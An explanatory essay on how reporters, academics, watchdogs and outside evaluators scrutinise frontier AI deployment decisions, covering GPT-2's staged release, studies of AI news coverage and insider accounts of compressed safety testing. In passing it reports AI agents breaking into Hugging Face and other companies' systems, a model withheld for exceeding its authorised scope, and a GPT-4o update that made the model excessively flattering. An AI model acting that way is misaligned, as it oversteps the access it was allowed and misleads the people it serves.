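# How Journalists and Outside Critics Scrutinise the Release of Frontier AI Models

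## Which decisions are scrutinised, and by whom?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build AI models among the most capable of their time. After training a model, a developer makes deployment decisions about who may use it, from what date and with what restrictions. It usually makes these decisions alone, based on its own tests, although they can affect people who never chose to use the product. Reporters, academics, campaign groups and specialist testers try to check the decisions from outside.

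### The kinds of decision

Deployment covers more than the day of a product launch. A developer has at least eight courses open to it:

- Full release: everyone gets the model, sometimes with the files needed to run it. Google did this with its language model BERT in 2018, as the digital-rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) pointed out a few months later.
- Staged release: a limited group, or a limited version, comes first and wider access follows. OpenAI took this course with GPT-2 in 2019.
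- Restricted access: only chosen users get the model, as when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology partners in April 2026.
- Delay: the release is still to come, but later. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Scripps News's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
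- Withholding: the model never goes out. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its failures to stay within its authorised scope, and nearly two months later released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts.
- Changed safeguards: the model stays in use under different controls. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI cut off internet access for its most capable systems before it resumed training them.
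- Withdrawal: the developer takes back something already in use. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, days after shipping it, because the update had made the model excessively flattering.
- Internal use: the company's own staff put the model to work. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones, Scripps News reported.

These labels are easier to apply in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI appeared to be withholding GPT-2, since it had named no date for publishing the full model, but by May it was describing its policy as a staged release. The definition doesn't cover decisions about training, though critics rarely separate them from decisions about release. When Anthropic paused general releases, it also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and commentators judged both steps together.

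### What developers publish

Outsiders usually start from two documents. The first is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for dangerous capabilities. It typically covers a few areas, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each area, it describes levels of capability, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards each level requires. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for safeguards before deployment at its "High" level, and during development as well at its "Critical" level.

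A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies one model. In it, the developer reports the tests it ran and their results, the risks it found, the safeguards it added and, usually, where it places the model under its safety framework. These documents have grown. OpenAI released an early model card with GPT-2 to warn users of the model's biases. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

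A critic can use both documents to check whether a company followed its own rules. This check is limited because the same company wrote the rules, chose the tests and reported the scores. If the model isn't publicly available, most readers have nothing to compare the card with.

The difficulty is worse when the decision results in no product. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software commentator asked how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the company had really postponed its training run, since no outsider saw the original date or will see the day training begins. He found a partial check in Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, he believed that the company had postponed something, but he doubted nearly everything else about the announcement.

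### Four kinds of critic

Reporters seldom have more access to a model than the public does, apart from occasional previews. But they have sources and documents, and they can ask questions that a company would rather answer than ignore. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test. Reporters want to establish what happened and why it matters to readers. They work fast, and industry people are prominent among their sources.

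Academic researchers want findings that hold beyond a single case, so they run experiments and surveys and try to reproduce results. This work is slow and generally requires access to the model. Withholding a model therefore hampers them more than it hampers reporters. Some get round this by building a copy, others by signing an agreement with the developer.

Watchdog groups are non-profit organisations that monitor developers and publicise what they regard as failures. They mostly use public material to compare a company's commitments with its conduct, and they want the conduct or the law to change. Broader advocacy groups such as EFF do similar work when a release affects the issues they campaign on. An advocate can be accurate but select only the facts that support the campaign, so readers need to consider what the group left out as well as whether its claims are true.

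Outside evaluators test models or investigate incidents. They often have better access than other critics, but the developer often grants that access and can attach conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has proposed placing evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Evaluators can also work without a developer's help, but their conclusions are then less certain. After AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce wrote that it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics matched agent activity it had previously traced to the company.

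These roles overlap, since a university team that tests an unreleased model under contract is acting as an evaluator. Some of the most important evidence comes from none of the four roles. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible.

### The policy stage and the outcome stage

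Critics can know different things at different stages of a release. In the policy stage, people write, announce and argue over the rules or plan for a release before anyone knows the results. The evidence at that point consists of texts, test scores, forecasts and judgements about motive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is typical of this stage. It appeared one day after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and disputed its premises. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, whereas Amodei seemed to him to rely on domestic measures. No observation available in December 2026 could have settled that disagreement.

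In the outcome stage, people can observe what a model has done in use or under live test. The evidence includes logs, harm to victims, cases of misuse and sometimes an uneventful record. A model can be in both stages at once, and a staged release almost guarantees this, because people are using the early version while the developer is still deciding about the next.

### Algorithmic accountability reporting

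Journalists had a method for investigating automated systems before frontier models existed. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos calls it algorithmic accountability reporting, which applies the press's traditional watchdog role to the power people exercise through algorithms. His leading example is ProPublica's 2016 series "Machine Bias". The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores that Broward County, Florida, used to rate defendants' risk of reoffending, then compared them with the defendants' records over the following two years. They found that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be labelled high-risk and then not be rearrested.

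Diakopoulos identifies four angles that recur in such stories: discrimination, mistaken predictions or classifications, breaches of legal or social norms, and misuse by the people operating the system. Broward County was also an example of misuse, because it applied a version of the score calibrated for men to women. Diakopoulos explains auditing more fully than the other methods he describes. An investigator repeatedly varies a system's inputs, records the outputs and infers from the pattern how the system behaves. The German group AlgorithmWatch used this method to collect almost 6 million Google search results from more than 4,000 volunteers. He advises journalists to concentrate on outcomes and leave the exact mechanism to others, because showing that a system discriminates is usually a more useful first step than explaining how.

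Much of this carries over to a chatbot, which anyone can question a thousand times. A company's decision to release the chatbot is different. It happens once, so outsiders cannot vary the inputs, and if the company withholds the model, they have no outputs to record. Records requests are also of little use, because freedom-of-information law covers public bodies such as Broward County but not a private developer's internal deliberations. Even where a government uses a private supplier's software, an exemption for trade secrets can block the request, as Diakopoulos explained in an earlier report, Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014).

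That earlier report is also the better starting point for examining deployment decisions. Diakopoulos urged investigators to treat algorithms as human creations and to consider the intentions and institutional processes behind them. These are background in an audit, but a story about a release is mostly about them: who saw which test result, whether anyone objected, and what the company stood to lose by waiting. To report that story, a journalist needs insiders, internal documents and corporate filings more than software for collecting data.

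A standard of judgement is also harder to find. Diakopoulos observes that nobody can identify a newsworthy error without first defining what is normal. For a release decision, the most convenient definition is the developer's own safety framework, but using it lets the company set the terms on which critics judge it.

His advice about outcomes needs the most amendment. At the policy stage there are no outcomes to report, and a harmless result later does not show that the decision was sound, because a reckless release may cause no harm through luck. If a year passes without incident after a cautious release, the caution may have worked, or there may never have been much danger.

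### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and could continue a given opening for a page or more in coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI was releasing a research paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size. The company withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, impersonations and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work. It hoped the delay would allow time for a discussion.

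The discussion started at once, and much of it concerned OpenAI's publicity. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the episode a fear-mongering publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, objected that withholding the model would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious groups from copying it. EFF complained that a few journalists had received access to the full model while academics had not, and that OpenAI had published a list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from information security, where a researcher keeps quiet about a flaw until the vendor has repaired it. Nobody could repair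 society's exposure to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for disclosure.

Critics also faulted the press. In a blog post reproduced by Zeus News, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued that GPT-2 was sound but ordinary work that tens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. He blamed the uproar partly on newsrooms, which are under pressure to publish more and find convenient stories on the blogs of famous laboratories. The Next Web found much of the reporting deep but criticised the headlines, which had probably left the public believing that the text generator was too dangerous to release.

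*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that developers had to weigh misuse before publishing. In October 2019, before the final version of GPT-2 was released, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* described nearly a year of "suspense and controversy" over the model.

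In May OpenAI released a second, larger version of GPT-2 and called its plan "staged release". It defined this as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each step to study the effects, so the stages were based more on model size than on groups of users. Meanwhile, selected partners could study the larger versions. In August OpenAI published a version with 774 million parameters, about half the full size. GPT-2 was then at two stages at once, with the smaller versions public and the full model still limited to partners. OpenAI said it expected to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the half-size version could change its mind.

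The evidence that summer was mixed on whether to release GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. Automatic detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent. But the company had also spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, which made continued secrecy look less useful. Vanya Cohen, who helped rebuild the model, told MIT Technology Review in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but might be valuable as a precedent.

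OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, judging by the date of Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). The Cornell team had asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91 against 6.72 for the half-size one. This small gain made OpenAI more willing to publish. Another partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, though it had not shown that any had done so. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

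Chollet and OpenAI could each cite that result as support, since it is consistent with both a model that was never very dangerous and a release slow enough for people to prepare. OpenAI and partners it chose did much of the searching for misuse, over nine months in which the public had only the smaller versions. Other groups had built similar systems by then, so even a confirmed case of misuse would not necessarily have resulted from OpenAI's decision.

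## Is news coverage of AI companies mostly critical?

People who build AI often complain, as Lipton did about the GPT-2 stories, that newsrooms turn ordinary research into a sensation. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen writes that many computer scientists in the private sector privately describe the coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Researchers who study the press mostly say the opposite, that reporters amplify the hype by repeating what companies claim about their products.

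Neither complaint fits the counts very well. In a comparison of newspapers from four regions, about a third of North American articles on AI were negative, and the share was much lower in the other regions. Yet studies of British news outlets and of the New York Times both found that people from industry were the largest group of sources.

These figures come from content analyses, in which researchers use fixed rules to classify many articles by features such as topic, tone and people quoted, then count the results. Nearly all of these studies look at coverage of AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about coverage of AI companies. An article can be pessimistic about the technology without criticising anything a company did.

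### Who supplies the stories

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the unique sources came from industry, and most of those were chief executives or other senior managers. Industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as universities and six times as many as government. Elon Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles.

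Brennen linked these results to the news industry's cuts to specialist science and technology reporting. The study offers little evidence about how reporters treat the release of a frontier model, though, because it came out before OpenAI announced GPT-2 and much of the coverage it counted was consumer news.

Academics made up about 17 per cent of the British sources, but a follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, gives reasons to doubt that they balanced the executives. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) listed the 150 most cited AI scholars with university email addresses in Britain, and the same number in the United States. They then searched for each name in 34 British and 80 American news outlets, in articles going back to 1980. About 16 per cent of the scholars also had an industry affiliation, and they received 64.8 per cent of all the news mentions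 but only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations. Ten scholars in each country received 70 per cent or more of the mentions, and over half of the scholars had none.

The figures don't show that industry money buys publicity. Companies recruit academics who are already prominent, so fame may come before the affiliation. Companies do also have large press offices, and one British technology journalist estimated getting at least one email mentioning AI every day. Newsroom habits add to the concentration, because reporters under time pressure go back to people who have given them usable quotes. Some admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets or from press releases.

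The more recent study, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), examined a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone the articles mentioned, quoted or not, 61 per cent worked in commercial technology and 3.5 per cent belonged to civil society organisations, such as campaign groups and charities.

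The two studies cover different countries, and the second covers one newspaper over three months, so the difference between 33 and 67 per cent doesn't show a rise. Barakat doesn't say how many articles the sample contained, so it is hard to tell how much a few busy executives affected the result.

Source counts also treat every quotation alike. Google's admission of the Gemini break-ins, made in response to a newspaper's inquiry, would count as an industry source, and so would a chief executive's remarks at a product launch. A high share of industry sources shows that companies get to speak, but reporters have to question companies to hold them to account.

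### How negative the tone is

Most older research found the tone favourable. Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 published studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them. He also cites a Canadian team that found very few critical voices in Canada's established media, which treated AI more as business news than as science. He concludes that coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. Nielsen is partly summarising his own side of the debate, since he co-wrote the 2018 study. Most of the work he relies on also predates the surge in reporting on generative AI.

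In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked whether North American newspapers are especially negative about AI or negative about most things. They searched for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They then used GPT-4o to select the 8,924 articles with AI as a central topic. For comparison, they randomly sampled 1,000 articles per region from the rest, which were mainly about something else.

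GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated every article as negative, neutral or positive, and summarised the moral of each story in a few keywords. North American articles on AI had a 33.1 per cent probability of being negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other regions. For the comparison articles from the same papers, the probability was 40.8 per cent in North America and 14.9 to 24.5 per cent elsewhere. If these ratings are right, North American journalists are more critical than others on most subjects, but somewhat less critical of AI than of other subjects.

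The articles' morals followed a similar pattern. Piper and Pearman counted an article as cautionary if at least one of its keywords was on a list that included risk, privacy and accountability. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than articles from other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for tone, in effect comparing articles with the same tone. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out, so no single newspaper accounts for it.

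These results are tentative, partly because the same models judged both the tone and the moral of each article. A model is likely to rate a story about a danger as negative, so adjusting for tone may remove some of the concern about AI that the study was meant to measure. Piper and Pearman also acknowledge that their method can't establish what causes what. Human readers checked the keywords for 100 articles and found most of them relevant, but the paper reports no such check on the tone ratings.

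The comparison with other subjects has a more specific weakness. The instructions in the paper's appendix are for judging how a story represents AI, not how negative the story is overall. If the models received the same instructions for the comparison articles, some of which hardly mention AI, it is hard to know what the 40.8 per cent figure measures.

The choice of newspapers also matters. The Wall Street Journal supplied 39 per cent of the North American articles on AI, and the sample included no European outlet. China Daily, a state newspaper, supplied about two-fifths of the Chinese articles. A low rate of negative stories in China Daily may reflect restrictions on what its journalists can print.

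Three other counts use later articles. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* classified only headlines. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) coded articles by hand, but only those about AI in Danish companies. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reported on a review by the media-monitoring firm CARMA that compared emotions instead of tone.

| Source | Sample | Period | Measure | Result |
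|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman, North America only | 2,832 articles on AI | January 2022 to September 2024 | Tone of the article | 33.1% negative |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 to July 2025 | Tone of the headline | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |
| Constructive Institute | 498 articles | 2025 | Tone of the article | 47% positive, 32% neutral |
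| Doglu, on CARMA's review | 3,481 articles | July to September 2026 | Emotion | 38% fear, 32% excitement |

The differences probably come as much from what each team measured as from any change over time. Headlines often have no room for a judgement, which would explain why more than three-quarters were neutral. The Danish articles were about firms in general, and a reporter has less to worry about when covering a company that is trying out new software than when covering the company that built it.

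CARMA's figures are the most recent, and Doglu describes them as the first in which fear exceeded excitement. In that quarter OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins, so a change of mood would not be surprising. Part of the shift could still come from the mix of outlets, because CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covered 37 national markets for 2025, while its *Perceptions of AI* (2026) covered 45 for the first half of 2026.

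### Which risks reach the news

Reporting on the dangers of AI has grown quickly. The share of Wall Street Journal articles that dealt with AI risks rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, most steeply after 2022, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). Which risks journalists cover depends on where they work and on their outlet's politics.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is based on 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dated from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o found at least one negative effect of AI in 12,385 of them, or about 40 per cent. An enthusiastic article with one sentence about job losses would count, so this figure doesn't measure tone. The model then sorted the effects into seven categories of risk,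 and an article could fall into more than one.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as inequality and lost jobs, appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles that reported a harm, 37.3 per cent of the American ones and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones. Malicious use, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, was most prominent in Australia at 38.6 per cent and least in the United States at 31.1 per cent. The category closest to a frontier developer's own safety tests covers unsafe, failing or limited AI systems. Its share was highest in Israel at 21.4 per cent, followed by the United States at 20.0 per cent.

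The researchers grouped US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-wing outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harms least often, in 25.7 per cent of their articles, compared with 35.1 to 40.2 per cent for the other groups. They reported malicious use (43.1 per cent) and discrimination and toxic content (36.1 per cent) more often than any other group.

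Right-wing and left-wing outlets could raise different concerns within the same category. On discrimination, right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and about Gemini's pictures of America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. On safety, left-wing outlets were more likely to report that a chatbot's guardrails were easy to break, while right-wing outlets were more likely to report that AI might wipe out humanity. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so the percentages for that group are less reliable than the rest.

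Brennen and Nielsen found a related split in Britain in 2018. Right-leaning newspapers stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, were reported in 50.6 per cent of the articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 per cent, and existential risks, meaning human extinction or the loss of control over AI, in 7.24 per cent. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued that news about possible extinction draws attention away from present harms. Such stories were a small minority, but they may still have this effect, because a few vivid stories can outweigh many dull ones.

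GPT-4o's labels in the 27-country study were rough, scoring 0.60 against those of human coders on a scale where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.90 in the six-country study. The researchers therefore reported only the six of twelve categories in which the model had caught at least 70 per cent of the cases. Those six exclude system and operational risks, which would cover unsafe or unreliable models.

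Both studies also miss most newspapers that charge their readers. For the six-country study, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had listed, partly because of paywalls. Piper and Pearman's North American sample has the opposite bias, since it consists of four large subscription newspapers. Any difference between their results and those of the other two studies could reflect the kind of outlet sampled.

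### How coverage can be negative and still depend on companies

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that the newspapers were generally cautious and paid more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. Their tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. The simplest explanation is that other sources make the coverage more cautious, but journalists may also look for outside opinions mainly when they already doubt a product. A reporter can still write with suspicion about a company that supplies most of a story's facts and quotations.

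Some of the alarm comes from the companies. OpenAI said that GPT-2 might be dangerous, and journalists repeated the claim in headlines. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic said that some of the most prominent people in AI had told the public their product would put most people out of work, and he thought reporters had to ask them about it. An article based on such a warning is likely to count as negative in one study and as industry-sourced in another, even if it contains no criticism of the company. A warning about a product's power can even work as advertising, as Chollet suspected in 2019.

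Barakat found that the "experts" who explained what a technology could do in the New York Times articles were typically industry insiders. Academics and campaigners appeared less often, and usually as sceptics, regardless of what they had actually said. One article set out the views of named technology leaders, then reported that unnamed "civil society groups and academics" were warning about regulation. A sentence like that makes a story sound more critical, but readers learn little about the objection or how to check it.

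Tone may also matter less than the assumptions behind it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found less plain hype than they might have expected from the usual complaints about AI coverage. But the newspapers repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable and its course as unknown. A reporter who assumes the impact is unavoidable can be very worried about AI and still not ask whether a company should have released a particular model.

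When journalists rely on companies for information, coverage of deployment decisions probably suffers most in the choice of subjects. If announcements prompt most stories, decisions made without one will tend to go uncovered. A developer has good reason to brief reporters on a new model, but much less reason to tell them that its staff have begun using an unreleased one or that it has relaxed a safeguard. Incident databases, which draw mostly on news reports, will have some of the same gaps.

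### What the studies miss about releases

The two large samples, Piper and Pearman's and the one Allaham and colleagues drew from six countries, cover AI in general and end in autumn 2024, before the withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The counts from 2025 and 2026 don't separate articles about releases from other AI news either. None of these studies therefore measured whether the press is hostile to frontier developers' deployment decisions or soft on them.

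CARMA's 2025 study of 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets comes a little closer, because it broke down coverage by company. OpenAI received 22 per cent of the company-specific coverage and Anthropic received 4 per cent. Among AI leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman received 33 per cent of the attention and Anthropic's Amodei received 4 per cent. CARMA also found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not earned it substantially better coverage than its rivals.

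Reporters are unlikely to scrutinise a company much if they seldom write about it, though not all coverage is scrutiny. The figures predate the Mythos Preview decision and Anthropic's pause in general releases, and the company's share of coverage may well have changed since.

The best evidence here on coverage of releases themselves is the judgement of people who watch the press. Felix Simon, a researcher who has studied AI in the news, told Straight Arrow News that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He thought they concentrated on big model releases and underestimated the effects AI was already having. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said that launch stories may ask important questions but that "what is missing is follow-up reporting". It takes longer to find out whether a product worked, whether people adopted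 it and what the trade-offs were, and by then newsrooms have often moved on to the next launch. She blamed the speed of releases and a news industry in which a story can lose its value if it is a day late.

A researcher could test these informed impressions by collecting the articles about a set of releases and coding who prompted each story, who spoke in it and whether it challenged the developer's decision. Repeating the count some months later would show how many outlets had gone back to check. Piper and Pearman have made their annotated articles available, so part of the material already exists for releases up to September 2024.

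## What do insiders and internal documents reveal?

A company makes most of its choices about a release before announcing it. Reporters learn about those choices from people who work there or used to, and from documents the company never meant to publish. These sources have shown that OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests on GPT-4o in a single week, and that Meta's written rules let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. They have been much less useful for determining whether a model was dangerous.

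### How inside evidence reaches print

Many of these stories rely on current employees who speak anonymously. The reporter normally knows who they are, but readers get only a phrase such as "familiar with the matter", which could describe the engineer who ran a test or a colleague who only heard about it. Employees have good reason to ask for anonymity, since they can lose their jobs or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Anonymity also protects their reputations if they turn out to be wrong.

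Former employees are freer to use their names, which lets readers check what job they did and when they left. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet launch dates. He was describing what he had seen himself, but he left three months before GPT-4o came out, so he could not have watched its final tests.

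A leaked document doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and the company can confirm or deny that it is genuine, but the person who leaks it still decides which pages a reporter sees. Lawsuits can produce records that nobody would have volunteered, because each side can demand the other's emails and question its executives under oath. Some cases have also brought users' chat logs into court.

The parties to a lawsuit select their evidence too. Days after Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, the company published some of its founders' old emails. In one, from January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The exchange shows that, three years before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, its founders had discussed keeping research back. But OpenAI chose the exchange to answer Musk's charge that the company had betrayed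 its original purpose, and it includes nothing about how OpenAI would test a model.

### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week for GPT-4o, which it had released that May. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish by a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

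A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, also spoke anonymously and confirmed that they had taken a single week. He called the timing "squeezed" but thought the week was sufficient. His team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

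Under the fallback plan, OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found, which makes the launch party look less reckless. But the plan could only work if a week was long enough to find any problem. The deadline limited the time for review as well as for testing. The representative had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

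According to the Post, the employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, so none of this amounts to a claim that the model was dangerous. They were dismayed that the company treated its new safety framework as an afterthought at the first big chance to apply it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggested that managers might have thought the risks of current models were exaggerated. If so, managers and staff may have disagreed less about GPT-4o than about the habits the company was forming for later models.

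The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 did not prove the sources right, because the fault came from a change made long after launch and the hurried tests of 2024 were meant to detect catastrophic dangers.

### Days instead of months for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a summary by the technology site ZDNET. The sources said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. The newest model involved was o3, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

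Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one person familiar with that work said that dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into the testing. This is probably the most useful detail in the story, because it explains why the lost time might matter. Another source called the new pace "reckless", which shows how strongly the person felt but gives readers nothing to check.

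Each source could see only part of the work. An outside tester knows how long OpenAI gave the outside testers, but the company's own staff may have started earlier. One former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether OpenAI had done it. Eight people could together give a fair picture of the testing if they came from different teams, but they might all be repeating one complaint if they worked on the same team.

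OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models given extra training on specialist data, to see how much help a determined wrongdoer might get with, for instance, a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Anyone could partly check that claim against OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* pointed out that the report gave such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

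A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that was still changing. The company answered that these were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The number of days spent testing can indeed be misleading on its own, because a computer can run thousands of prepared questions overnight. But automation may save less time when people are looking for abilities nobody has thought to ask about.

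METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, supported part of the story under its own name. It received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before the model's release. Its evaluation of o3 also took "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR tested o3 only with simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps) and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

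When testers run out of time, they are more likely to miss something a model can do than to credit it with an ability it lacks. A pass after a few days is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a pass after several months, but a short test doesn't make the model itself more dangerous. OpenAI stated in the o3 system card that its Safety Advisory Group had found the model below the "High" threshold in every category it tracked. The eight sources gave readers reason to trust that finding less, but they didn't show that it was wrong.

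OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the team's responsibilities among senior staff elsewhere, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

The Post's sources had reason to fear retaliation. In May 2024, two months before that story, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and carried his signature. OpenAI said it would remove some of the harsher terms.

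If former employees could lose much of their pay under the agreements for criticising OpenAI, their silence before 2024 is not evidence that they were satisfied with its safety work.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about AI. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that barred criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also had an anonymous hotline for employees.

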